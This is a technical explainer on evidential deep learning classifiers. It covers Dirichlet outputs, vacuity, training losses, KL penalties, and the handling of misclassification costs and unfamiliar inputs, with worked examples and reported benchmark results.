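# Evidential deep learning with misclassification costs and out-of-distribution inputs

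## What is an evidential classifier, and what is a misclassification cost?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one of K classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which usually output a list of K probabilities that add up to one. An evidential classifier is a neural network that instead outputs a probability distribution over all such lists. This distribution provides both a best guess at the class probabilities and a measure of how much support that guess has. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the method, which is called evidential deep learning (EDL).

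A misclassification cost is a number that represents how harmful a particular mistake is. Classifying a tumour as healthy tissue does more harm than sending a healthy patient for a second scan, and a table of these costs can guide which class to choose when the input is unclear. *Not all Mistakes are Equal* (Sensoy, Saleki and colleagues, 2020), an extended abstract for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, proposed combining these costs with evidential classifiers and left the implementation to later work. *Misclassification Risk and Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Classifiers* (Sensoy, Saleki and colleagues, 2021) built and tested the method for the computer-vision conference WACV, and *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) extended it.

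### Softmax and cross-entropy

The last layer of an ordinary classification network yields K real numbers z_1, …, z_K, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Training adjusts the network's weights to make a loss small. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which equals −log p_y for an input whose true class is y. It is zero when the true class has probability 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

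That formula depends only on p_y. Suppose a scan shows a malignant tumour, and the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to "malignant" and the remaining 0.4 to "suspicious" and "healthy". The loss is −log 0.6, about 0.51, however the 0.4 is divided, although a verdict of "suspicious" leads to another examination and a verdict of "healthy" sends the patient home. Sensoy and colleagues began their 2021 paper by criticising cross-entropy training for ignoring the misclassification costs of different errors.

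This omission matters mainly when the network's probabilities are poor. Each class is the true one for some training examples, so the average cross-entropy over the whole training set is smallest when the outputs match the real frequencies of all K classes for each kind of input. A network close to this minimum would also give roughly correct probabilities for the wrong classes, and its user could apply the misclassification costs afterwards.

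Softmax probabilities can be very poor on inputs unlike the training data. The 2018 paper demonstrates this with LeNet, a small image network, and a handwritten 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The image turns counterclockwise in steps from 0 to 180 degrees. At small angles, the softmax network confidently predicts a 1. It predicts a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, assigning the wrong digit a high probability in both ranges. (In the 2024 version of the demonstration, the first wrong answer is a 7, between 70 and 100 degrees.) With the evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues, the class probabilities fall sharply and the uncertainty rises after about 50 degrees. This single example is little evidence of how often either network behaves this way.

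The softmax formula is part of the explanation. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, because the added factor cancels. Logits of (2, 0) and (12, 10), for example, both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The output therefore depends on the differences between logits and not on their overall level. The exponential also magnifies these differences, so in a two-class problem a lead of 5 gives a probability above 0.99. A badly rotated 1 may resemble every digit only faintly, but a slight advantage for the 2 can still produce a probability near 1.

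### The Dirichlet distribution

What an evidential classifier adds is a distribution over probability vectors. Write π = (π_1, …, π_K) for a list of class probabilities. All possible lists together form a region that mathematicians call the simplex. For three classes it is a triangle in which each corner stands for certainty about one class and the centre stands for equal probabilities. The Dirichlet distribution spreads probability over this region. It has K positive parameters α_1, …, α_K, and its density at π is proportional to the product of the terms π_k^(α_k − 1). With S for the sum of the parameters, known as the strength,

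mean of π_k = α_k / S

variance of π_k = α_k (S − α_k) / (S² (S + 1))

The mean serves as the predicted probability of class k. The variance expresses how far the true probability might lie from it.

For three classes, a Dirichlet distribution with α = (1, 1, 1) makes every probability vector equally likely, while one with α = (10, 10, 10) has its density concentrated around the centre. Both have a mean of one third for each class, but the standard deviation of each π_k is about 0.24 in the first case and about 0.08 in the second. A softmax network would output (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in both cases. In *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of evidential methods, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) treat the main attraction of the approach as the ability of a Dirichlet distribution, unlike a single list of probabilities, to distinguish equally likely classes from an absence of evidence.

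The parameters can be read as counts. For example, an urn holds balls of three colours in unknown proportions. Someone starts from (1, 1, 1) and draws 1 red, 4 green and 14 blue balls, returning each ball after the draw. Bayes' theorem then gives a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (2, 5, 15), so the expected share of blue is 15/22, or about 0.68. Drawing nine balls of each colour instead gives (10, 10, 10). The expected shares are still equal, as they were at the start, but there is now good evidence that the three colours are about equally common.

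### Evidence, belief mass and vacuity

An evidential network replaces the softmax of an ordinary network with a function whose values are never negative, such as the exponential or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It also requires a different loss. The K outputs c_1, …, c_K are the evidence for each class. The standard model adds one prior count per class, so α_k = c_k + 1 and S = K + c_1 + … + c_K.

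The 2018 paper takes its vocabulary from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, a generalisation of Bayesian probability in which some belief may be assigned to the whole set of possibilities without being divided among them. Subjective logic, a later formalism, links these assignments to Dirichlet distributions. The belief mass for class k is b_k = c_k / S, and the undivided remainder, called the vacuity, is u = K / S. Together, the belief masses and the vacuity add up to 1. With no evidence, S equals K and the vacuity is 1; it falls towards zero as evidence accumulates.

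Sensoy and colleagues work through an example with ten classes, where the belief mass is 0.8 for the first class and zero for the other nine. The vacuity is then 0.2, the strength is S = 10 / 0.2 = 50, and the evidence for the first class is 50 × 0.8 = 40. The parameters are α = (41, 1, …, 1). The predicted probability of the first class is 41/50 = 0.82, slightly more than its belief mass, because the vacuity is split equally among the ten classes, adding 0.02 to each.

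Vacuity depends only on the sum of the parameters, so it can be low even when the evidence favors no class. For example, the distribution with parameters (10, 10, 10) has a vacuity of 3/30 = 0.1, although the evidence is 9 for each class.

The word "evidence" also suggests more than the definition supports. The urn example counts actual draws, but in a network c_k is the value of a fitted function, so an output of 40 does not mean that the training data contained 40 similar images. Whether the value is small for a strange input depends on how training shaped the function far from the data. Ulmer and colleagues make the same point about the textbook pictures of Dirichlet outputs, which show idealised behaviour that ordinary training does not encourage.

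### Unfamiliar inputs and kinds of uncertainty

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. The usual example is a letter shown to a digit classifier. Researchers often take these letters from notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in many typefaces. None of the ten digits is a correct answer, so the best output is one with high uncertainty.

The literature distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which arises from the process that generates the data (for instance, when classes overlap), from epistemic uncertainty, which arises from lack of knowledge and which, on the usual account, more data would reduce. Ulmer and colleagues illustrate both with a classic data set of measurements from three species of iris. For a test flower whose petal size occurs in both versicolor and virginica, their evidential network concentrated its Dirichlet density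 between those two species. For a test point far from all three clusters, the density was almost uniform, whereas an ensemble of 50 networks still gave more probability to two of the species. These are only two points in a toy problem, chosen to show the idea at its best.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), by Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman, treats the division between the two kinds of uncertainty as relative to the model and the context. If botanists measured another feature of the flowers, two species that overlap in petal size might separate. Uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric would then be epistemic, and a larger model with enough data could reduce it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects to the phrase "more data". Some uncertainty is due to lack of knowledge and yet remains after any number of further samples from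 the same source, while a single sample from elsewhere would remove it. The digit classifier's uncertainty about a letter is of this kind, since another million digits would teach the network nothing about letters.

Sensoy and colleagues offered vacuity as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. For comparisons with other methods, however, they and their later co-authors mostly use predictive entropy,

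H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K)

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all classes are equal. In the ten-class example above it is about 0.87, against a maximum of 2.30. The reason for the choice is fairness, since a softmax network has an entropy and no vacuity. But entropy looks only at the mean of the Dirichlet distribution. It is the same for (1, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 10), so a good score on entropy is no direct test of the feature that sets evidential classifiers apart.

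AUROC and AUPR measure how well an uncertainty value separates one group of inputs from another, such as errors from correct answers or letters from digits. If a user flags every prediction whose entropy exceeds a threshold, lowering the threshold flags more of the errors but also more of the correct answers. The ROC curve plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct answers flagged. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct answer. For example, if two errors have entropies of 1.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers have 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the error has the higher entropy in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Ranking predictions at random gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average. The precision-recall curve plots the share of flagged predictions that are errors (precision) against the share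 of all errors that are flagged (recall), and AUPR is the area under it.

AUPR is harder to compare between papers because its chance level is the share of errors in the data. For a classifier with 100 errors among 10,000 test images, an uninformative score has an AUPR of about 0.01. Sensoy and colleagues write in a footnote that they balanced the two groups by oversampling before computing the ROC curves. Oversampling hardly changes AUROC, because each axis of the ROC curve is computed from only one group. If they also used the balanced data for their precision-recall curves, which is unclear from the footnote, the chance level for their AUPR values is 0.5.

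### Costs and the cheapest decision

In May 2016, a car under automated control hit a truck near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. The manufacturer said the vision system had mistaken the white truck for bright sky. Sensoy and colleagues used the case in 2020 to argue that some errors are more serious than others, because mistaking a truck for sky can be fatal, while mistaking sky for a truck usually causes needless braking.

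A cost matrix R puts numbers on such differences. Its entry R_yi is the cost of deciding for class i when the true class is y, and correct decisions cost zero. (The papers on evidential classifiers call it the risk matrix.) Given the matrix and the class probabilities, the choice is a matter of arithmetic. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the rule, though with the rows and columns of the matrix interchanged: choose the class i for which

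R_1i p_1 + R_2i p_2 + … + R_Ki p_K

is smallest. This is the minimum-expected-cost rule.

Suppose that a scan is either healthy or shows a tumour, an unnecessary follow-up costs 1 and a missed tumour costs 50. If the classifier gives the tumour a probability of 0.1, the expected cost of deciding "healthy" is 0.1 × 50 = 5, and that of deciding "tumour" is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Deciding "tumour" has the lower expected cost, although "healthy" is nine times as likely. The two expected costs are equal at a tumour probability of 1/(1 + 50), or about 0.02, and above that threshold the follow-up is the better choice. Elkan gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large credit-card payment that is most probably legitimate.

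Setting the cost of correct decisions to zero is a convention. It does not change which decision has the lowest expected cost, because adding a constant to all the costs for one true class raises the expected cost of every decision equally, but it does affect the totals. Elkan criticises a cost matrix published with a set of German credit data, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults and 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid. A refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the customer would have repaid, so the 1 is a missed profit, and adding it to loan losses misstates the bank's position. An average misclassification cost is best read as the extra cost compared with perfect decisions.

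The expected cost is linear in the predicted probabilities, so evidence affects it only through them. The spread of the Dirichlet distribution has no effect, and (1, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 10) lead to the same decision under any cost matrix. The amount of evidence can still matter because of the prior counts. Suppose an evidential network for the scans assigns all its evidence c to "healthy". The tumour class keeps its single prior count and has a probability of 1/(2 + c), so the rule selects "healthy" only once c exceeds 49. Below that point, the tumour's prior count alone is enough to prevent that choice. Cost-aware versions of the method let the network redistribute the prior counts among the classes for each input.

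## How does a network learn to output evidence?

Each training image has a class label, but no label for how much evidence the network should output, such as 40 units for a clear 7 and only 3 for a smudged one. An evidential network therefore has to learn the amount indirectly, through a loss that compares a Dirichlet distribution with a single correct class. Most disputes about standard EDL concern how this loss affects the amount of evidence, and they arise before misclassification costs are added to the training.

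### From logits to a Dirichlet distribution

A non-negative activation function turns each logit z_k into evidence c_k. Common choices are ReLU, the exponential and softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), which is a smooth version of ReLU that stays slightly above zero for negative logits. The exponential grows so quickly that it can cause numerical overflow. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) clamps the exponential's input to the range from −10 to 10, which limits the evidence for a class to about 22,000. Adding 1 to each c_k then gives α_k, and p_k = α_k / S.

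The evidence a logit produces depends on the activation. For logits of (2, 0, −3), the probability of the first class and the vacuity are 0.60 and 0.60 with ReLU, 0.53 and 0.51 with softplus, and 0.73 and 0.26 with the exponential. Training adapts the logits to the activation, so trained networks may differ less than this, but a unit of evidence has no fixed meaning across networks.

### Three losses

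Sensoy and colleagues derived three losses in 2018. The first treats the label as a single draw from the unknown class probabilities π. Averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, the probability of drawing the true class y is α_y / S, and the loss is its negative logarithm:

marginal likelihood loss = log S − log α_y

The second takes the ordinary cross-entropy −log π_y for each possible π and averages that:

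expected cross-entropy = ψ(S) − ψ(α_y)

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. It is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments, and the difference between its values at two whole numbers is a sum of reciprocals, for example ψ(50) − ψ(41) = 1/41 + 1/42 + … + 1/49.

The third loss averages the squared distance between π and the label vector, which has y_k = 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

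expected squared error = Σ (y_k − p_k)² + Σ p_k (1 − p_k) / (S + 1)

The first sum is the error of the mean, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. For the ten-class example with parameters (41, 1, …, 1), and for a network with no evidence, the losses are:

| Dirichlet parameters | True class | Marginal likelihood | Expected cross-entropy | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
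| (41, 1, …, 1) | the first | 0.198 | 0.201 | 0.042 |
| (41, 1, …, 1) | another | 3.91 | 4.48 | 1.64 |
| (1, 1, …, 1) | any | 2.30 | 2.83 | 0.98 |

Of the 0.042 in the first row, 0.036 is error and 0.006 is variance.

Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared error because, in their trials, the two logarithmic losses produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results. They left a theoretical explanation to future work. As the table shows, the squared error can never exceed 2, however much evidence the network assigns to a wrong class, while the other two losses keep growing.

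This limit seems to be a handicap on a harder problem. In *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, Pandey and Yu (2023) trained the same network with each loss on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. With the exponential activation, test accuracy was 43.0% for the squared error, 76.2% for the expected cross-entropy and 76.1% for the marginal likelihood. With softplus, it was 15.7% for the squared error and about 74% for each of the other two. The 2018 experiments used digits and five categories of photographs, so the original preference for the squared error may not extend to problems with many classes.

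Three propositions in the 2018 paper support using the squared error. The first is that the variance part is smaller than the error part for each class. The other two are that the total error part falls when evidence is added for the true class, and when evidence is removed from the wrong class with the largest parameter. Sensoy and colleagues conclude from the first that fitting the data has priority over reducing the variance. The proposition doesn't establish this, because it compares the sizes of the two parts, while training follows their slopes. With two classes and all the evidence on the true one, for example, the error part is 2/S² and the variance part is nearly as large, so both fall at almost the same rate.

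All three propositions concern a single example with a known label. They imply nothing about the evidence for an input outside the training set, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier.

### The penalty on misleading evidence

A large circle in a digit image is a good reason to expect a 0, but some 6s contain one too. If such 6s are rare, a network can lower its total loss by keeping the evidence for 0 high, even if it occasionally misclassifies a 6. Sensoy and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that was meant to shrink the total evidence to zero for an example that the network cannot classify correctly.

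The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, between a modified Dirichlet distribution and the uniform one with parameters (1, …, 1). The modification resets the parameter of the true class to 1 and leaves the others alone. With α̃_k for the modified parameters and S̃ for their sum,

KL = log Γ(S̃) − log Γ(K) − Σ log Γ(α̃_k) + Σ (α̃_k − 1)(ψ(α̃_k) − ψ(S̃))

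where Γ is the gamma function. This masking exempts correct evidence. If the first class is the true one for (41, 1, …, 1), the modified parameters are all 1 and the penalty is zero. (The cost-aware loss of 2021 uses a different target distribution.)

If the true class is a different one, the penalty is 13.4. The squared error for the same mistake is 1.64, so at full weight the penalty makes up most of the loss on a confident error. Early in training, when many predictions are wrong, the penalty could drive the evidence for those examples to zero before the network has found the patterns needed to classify them. Sensoy and colleagues therefore multiply the penalty by min(1, t/10), where t is the number of passes through the training data, or epochs.

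This gradual start, known as annealing, makes a large difference to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, Chen and colleagues measured 88.5% accuracy for standard EDL with the annealed penalty, 75.0% with a constant weight of 1, and 90.2% without any penalty.

They also object to the penalty's purpose. It applies to every training example, including ones the network classifies correctly, and is smallest when the wrong classes have no evidence. But a badly written 3 may look somewhat like an 8, so some evidence for 8 is reasonable. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, adding the penalty reduced the average evidence per test image from 1,123 to 283 for the true class and from 49 to 1.7 for the other classes combined.

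Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) make the opposite criticism in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*. Masking leaves the evidence for the true class unlimited, and they argue that a network can therefore lower its loss by inflating its outputs, which then produces large evidence even for random noise. They apply the KL divergence to all classes, so that evidence for the true class is penalized too. The CIFAR-10 figures only partly support their diagnosis, because evidence for the true class still fell to a quarter under the masked penalty. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the loss fitting probabilities, so that the true class needs less evidence once the wrong classes have almost none.

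### The relation to cross-entropy

The marginal likelihood loss equals −log(α_y / S), which is the ordinary cross-entropy of the predicted probability. Omitting the added 1 and setting α_k = exp(z_k) turns α_y / S into the softmax formula and the loss into the standard classification loss. Every softmax network therefore formally outputs a Dirichlet distribution, whose strength is the sum of the exponentials. Adding a constant to all the logits changes this sum but not the loss, so training does not push the strength toward a useful value.

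Adding 1 to the evidence makes the predicted probabilities depend on the level of the logits as well as their differences. Softmax gives the same probabilities for logits of (2, 0), (12, 10) and (−8, −10), but exponential evidence plus 1 gives the first class probabilities of 0.81, 0.88 and 0.50. When every logit is very low, the network predicts nearly equal probabilities, and it must produce substantial evidence to predict a high probability. Even a loss that depends only on the mean can therefore influence the strength.

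*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of EDL is preserved if every loss depends only on the mean. Its plug-in losses evaluate the original loss at the predicted probabilities instead of averaging it over π. The plug-in version of the expected cross-entropy is the marginal likelihood loss, and the plug-in version of the expected squared error is the error part of that expected loss.

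The expected loss and the plug-in loss converge as evidence grows. In a Taylor expansion of the loss around the mean, the first-order term averages to zero because deviations in opposite directions cancel. The second-order term contains the variances and covariances of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrink in proportion to 1/(S + 1). For (41, 1, …, 1), the expected cross-entropy is 0.2007 and the plug-in value is 0.1985. For (410, 10, …, 10), which has the same mean and ten times the strength, the expected value is 0.1987. Cross-entropy requires a separate proof because its curvature is unbounded near a probability of zero, and the result holds only if the predicted probability of the true class stays above a fixed positive level. The approximation is worst when evidence is scarce. With no evidence, the ten-class table gives an expected value of 2.83 and a plug-in value of 2.30.

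Hayta and colleagues compared nine combinations of activation and loss on recordings of 30 spoken words. Accuracy varied little. It was 96.9% for the expected cross-entropy with a KL penalty, 96.8% for the plug-in version, about 96.6% for both squared-error versions and 97.2% for an ordinary softmax network.

They also let each model withhold its most uncertain answers until 99.9% of the rest were correct, and then measured the remaining correct answers as a share of all recordings. With entropy as the uncertainty value, softmax retained 88.4%, the expected cross-entropy 81.6% and its plug-in version 83.6%. With vacuity, the expected cross-entropy again retained 81.6%, but only 47.1% without the KL penalty. Adding the penalty to the softmax model raised its result for vacuity from 62.0% to 80.4%. The penalty appears to contribute more to making vacuity useful than averaging over π does.

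The plug-in cross-entropy result does not fit this account. The model has no KL penalty in the published settings, yet it retained 83.6% with vacuity as well. According to the approximation theorem, it should behave much like the expected cross-entropy without a penalty, at least where evidence is plentiful, and the gap between 83.6% and 47.1% is too large to attribute to variation between runs. The test also used only one data set and no unfamiliar inputs. It supports replacing the expected losses with simpler ones for accuracy and entropy, but whether this holds for vacuity is less certain.

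### Training examples with no evidence

Pandey and Yu identified a different weakness, in the activation function. Gradient-based training changes a logit in proportion to

(slope of the loss with respect to c_k) × (slope of c_k with respect to z_k)

and the second factor vanishes when there is no evidence. For ReLU it is exactly zero at every negative logit. For the exponential it equals c_k itself, and for softplus it also approaches zero with the evidence. If a training image receives no evidence for any class, the network's weights do not change in response to it, even though the correct label is available.

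With softmax cross-entropy, the gradient for each logit is p_k − y_k, which does not shrink when all the logits fall together. If all ten logits are −5, the gradient for the true class is −0.9 with softmax cross-entropy but about −0.006 with exponential evidence and the marginal likelihood loss, which is 150 times smaller. A network should output zero evidence for an unfamiliar input, but if it does so for a hard training image, it may never learn to classify that image.

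Pandey and Yu showed the effect in a small test. They trained a network on four images of digits, using ReLU, the squared error and no KL penalty. After a few iterations, the network output no evidence for two of the images, and its accuracy was still 50% after 100 iterations. A softmax network of the same design soon classified all four correctly.

The KL penalty cannot fix this, because it reduces evidence for wrong classes without adding any for the right one. This moves misclassified examples closer to the point where learning stops. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-100 with the penalty at full weight, the average evidence per class was at most 0.01 for all 50,000 training images with ReLU, 48,318 with the exponential, and 29,483 with softplus.

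The last figure is surprising because Pandey and Yu recommend the exponential based on a theorem about its larger gradients. The theorem compares activations at equal negative logits, but at equal evidence the exponential's slope is only slightly larger. For c_k = 0.01, the slope is 0.01 with the exponential and 0.00995 with softplus.

Their correction adds the loss term −u log c_y, where u is the vacuity, treated as a constant during each update. With the exponential activation, log c_y is the logit z_y, so the term's gradient with respect to z_y is −u. This gradient is −1 when there is no evidence, close to the softmax gradient for a badly missed class, and shrinks toward zero as evidence accumulates. With the correction, only 30 of the 50,000 images stayed below the 0.01 level. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 75.7% with the squared error, but only from 76.1% to 76.4% with the marginal likelihood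 loss.

Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, rewrote the term as −u z_y, active only while z_y is negative, so that it also works with other activations. They tested one of their own, which is exponential for negative logits and linear for positive ones, and found accuracies similar to those of softplus. Their main results, for the marginal likelihood loss and averaged over three runs, include the following accuracies in per cent:

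| Data set | ReLU | Softplus | Softplus, corrected | Exponential | Exponential, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.5 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.5 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 33.1 | 90.3 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 90.6 |

The choice of activation matters far more here than the correction. ReLU fails on all the photographic data sets. With the other two activations, the correction improves results by 0.1 to 0.6 points, and some of these gains are within the variation between runs.

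The correction's value is clearer when the KL penalty is strong. At a weight of 1, the full weight of the 2018 schedule, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 34.3% without the correction and about 70% with it. The uncorrected model nevertheless had a lower calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy), at 1.6% against 26.4%. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to the uncorrected model's near-uniform predictions on many images, whose low confidence matched its low accuracy. The corrected model was severely underconfident, a problem they leave open.

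### Removing terms from the loss

Chen and colleagues simplified the loss instead. Their method, Re-EDL, drops both the KL penalty and the variance part of the expected squared error, leaving

Σ (y_k − α_k / S)²

It also replaces the fixed prior count of 1 with an adjustable constant λ, so that α_k = c_k + λ. An earlier version, R-EDL, makes the same changes but keeps the penalty.

The variance part always rewards more evidence, since it reaches zero only when the strength S is infinite. This is the argument against it, but the part that remains has the same property. With a prior count of 1 and all the evidence on the true class, the remaining part equals K(K − 1)/S², which also approaches zero only as S grows without limit. Results from trained networks are consistent with this. Without a KL penalty, the average evidence for the true class on CIFAR-10 was 830 with Re-EDL and 1,123 with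 standard EDL, so the change moderates the growth of evidence but doesn't stop it.

On CIFAR-10, dropping the KL penalty improved accuracy more than either of the other two changes. Standard EDL with its annealed penalty reached 88.5%. Dropping only the variance part gave 88.3%, adjusting only the prior count gave 89.3%, and dropping only the KL penalty gave 90.2%. Re-EDL, which makes all three changes, reached 90.1%, the same as a softmax network trained with either squared error or cross-entropy. The simplification therefore only recovers the accuracy lost to the penalty. On MNIST, the same changes raised accuracy from 98.2% to 99.4%, and R-EDL, which keeps the penalty, did almost as well.

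The penalty may slightly improve accuracy on degraded images. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, R-EDL was more accurate than Re-EDL at all eight noise levels, but the difference was never more than 1.5 points and was always smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

The adjustable prior count, λ, addresses a problem that grows with the number of classes. In a 100-class task with a prior count of 1 per class, a network that assigns 100 units of evidence to one class and none to the others predicts a probability of only 101/200, or about 0.5, for that class. A smaller λ makes the prediction follow the proportions of the evidence more closely. Chen and colleagues used validation data to select a λ of 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST. Tang and colleagues claim to prove that a prior count of exactly 1 is best, because it minimises an upper bound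 on their model's error on new data from the same source. Their framework allows only prior counts of at least 1, so the result does not rule out smaller values.

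## How are misclassification costs built into the training?

Like cross-entropy, standard EDL losses don't account for misclassification costs. Sensoy and colleagues bring the cost matrix into training through an extra output, which redistributes the prior counts for each input, and through an extra term in the loss.

### Two outputs from one network

The last layer of a classification network computes the logits from a list of features, g(x). The cost-aware network that Sensoy and colleagues built in 2021 has two such final layers, or heads, which both read g(x). One outputs the evidence c(x), as before. The other outputs the prior counts

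γ(x) = K · softmax(W g(x) + b)

where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of K biases. Both heads share all the earlier layers. In the version of LeNet for MNIST, g(x) has 500 entries, so the second head adds only 500 × 10 + 10 = 5,010 parameters.

Softmax outputs sum to 1, so the prior counts always sum to K, as they do in standard EDL. With three classes, a softmax output of (0.033, 0.3, 0.667) changes the counts from (1, 1, 1) to about (0.1, 0.9, 2). Because the total is fixed, the prior counts stay on the same scale as the evidence, and the second head doesn't affect the strength S or the vacuity K / S.

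The network now produces two Dirichlet distributions for each input. Dirichlet(c + 1) describes the class probabilities π, and training fits it to the labels. Dirichlet(c + γ) describes a second list of probabilities, p, on which the classifier bases its decision. The mean of p_i is

(c_i + γ_i) / S = belief mass of class i + vacuity × γ_i / K

The second head thus divides the vacuity among the classes. If the vacuity is 0.05, the head can move at most 5 percentage points of probability. Sensoy and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that, as a result, the prior counts have little influence when a wrong prediction comes with plenty of evidence, and the costs may not affect the decision.

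In subjective logic, the share of the vacuity that goes to each class is called the base rate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021), Hu and Khan use what they describe as the default values, a base rate of 1/K and a total prior weight of K, which together give one count per class. The quantity γ_i / K is a base rate that the network computes separately for each input.

Sensoy and colleagues call p the pignistic probabilities, a term from Philippe Smets's work on belief functions. Smets's rule, which *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) restates, converts beliefs into probabilities when someone has to make a decision. It divides any belief that covers several possibilities equally among them. Applied to an evidential network, the rule gives each class 1/K of the vacuity, so the predicted probabilities of standard EDL are already pignistic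 in Smets's sense. His rule does not account for costs, and the cost-aware version departs from equal division to reflect them. Smets's argument that his transformation is the only rational one therefore does not support the cost-aware version.

### The expected cost of a training example

Suppose the classifier drew its decision at random from p. For an image of true class y, the average cost would be the sum of the terms R_yi p_i. Averaging over the Dirichlet distribution replaces each p_i with its mean:

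expected cost = (R_y1 (c_1 + γ_1) + … + R_yK (c_K + γ_K)) / (K + c_1 + … + c_K)

In an example with a malignant tumour, deciding "healthy" costs 50 and deciding "suspicious" costs 5. The evidence for healthy, suspicious and malignant is (2, 1, 4). With one prior count per class, the total count S is 10 and the expected cost is (50 × 3 + 5 × 2) / 10 = 16. With prior counts of (0.1, 0.9, 2), the expected cost falls to 11.45.

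In use, the classifier selects the class with the largest mean rather than drawing one at random. The cost of that decision would be a poor training signal, because it stays constant until a different class has the largest mean and then jumps. The expected cost changes smoothly with the outputs, so it provides a gradient.

Adding the expected cost to the loss as it stands would create a perverse incentive, however. When the evidence for class j increases, the expected cost changes at the rate

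(R_yj − expected cost) / S

This rate is negative for every class that costs less than the current expected cost, including wrong ones. If the network cannot recognise the tumour and outputs no evidence, with equal prior counts, the expected cost is 55/3, or 18.3. Since "suspicious" costs only 5, adding 17 units of evidence for it lowers the expected cost to (50 + 5 × 18) / 20 = 7. This also lowers the vacuity from 1 to 0.15, so the output changes from maximum uncertainty to a confident wrong answer.

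Sensoy and colleagues therefore drop the denominator when they train both heads together. In the example, the remaining sum rises from 55 to 140 when the network adds the 17 units. Every unit of evidence for a wrong class now increases the loss in proportion to the cost of that class.

Without the denominator, evidence for the true class no longer affects the cost term, so only the rest of the loss trains the network to produce it. When the denominator is kept, this evidence reduces the expected cost faster than any other evidence, because a correct decision has zero cost.

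### The 2021 loss

For a training image of class y, the full loss is the sum of four terms:

1. ψ(S) − ψ(c_y + 1)
2. KL[ Dirichlet(c + 1) ‖ Dirichlet(c′ + 1) ]
3. κ (R_y1 c_1 + … + R_yK c_K)
4. κ (R_y1 γ_1 + … + R_yK γ_K)

Here c′ keeps the evidence for the true class and sets the rest to zero, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1.

The first term is the expected cross-entropy, which fits the evidence to the labels. Sensoy and colleagues found it less stable than the squared error in 2018. The 2021 paper does not explain why it uses cross-entropy instead, and says only that the other losses could replace it. Hayta and colleagues suspect that losses averaged over a Dirichlet distribution are more sensitive to training settings because they depend on both its mean and its strength, but they use this idea to motivate their own method and do not test it separately. The 2024 paper returns to the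 squared error, so its version of joint training differs from the 2021 version in this term as well as in the costs.

The KL term penalises evidence for wrong classes. The 2018 version removes the evidence for the true class before comparing two distributions, while the 2021 version keeps it in both. Both penalties are zero when no wrong class has any evidence, but when one does, the 2021 penalty is larger for a confidently correct image. With three classes and 5 units of evidence for one wrong class, the 2018 penalty is 1.50 however much evidence the true class has. The 2021 penalty is 1.50 if the true class has no evidence and 3.47 if it has 40 units.

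The 2021 formula also gives the KL term its full weight from the first epoch. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a constant full weight sharply reduced accuracy, though they used the earlier form of the penalty and a different network.

Only the third and fourth terms contain the costs. For the malignant tumour, with κ = 1/50, the first three terms have these values:

| Evidence for healthy, suspicious, malignant | Expected cross-entropy | KL term | Cost of the evidence |
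|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5, 40) | 0.16 | 3.47 | 0.5 |
| (5, 0, 40) | 0.16 | 3.47 | 5.0 |
| (0, 5, 0) | 2.59 | 1.50 | 0.5 |
| (5, 0, 0) | 2.59 | 1.50 | 5.0 |

Moving the stray evidence from "suspicious" to "healthy" leaves the first two terms unchanged and multiplies the third by ten.

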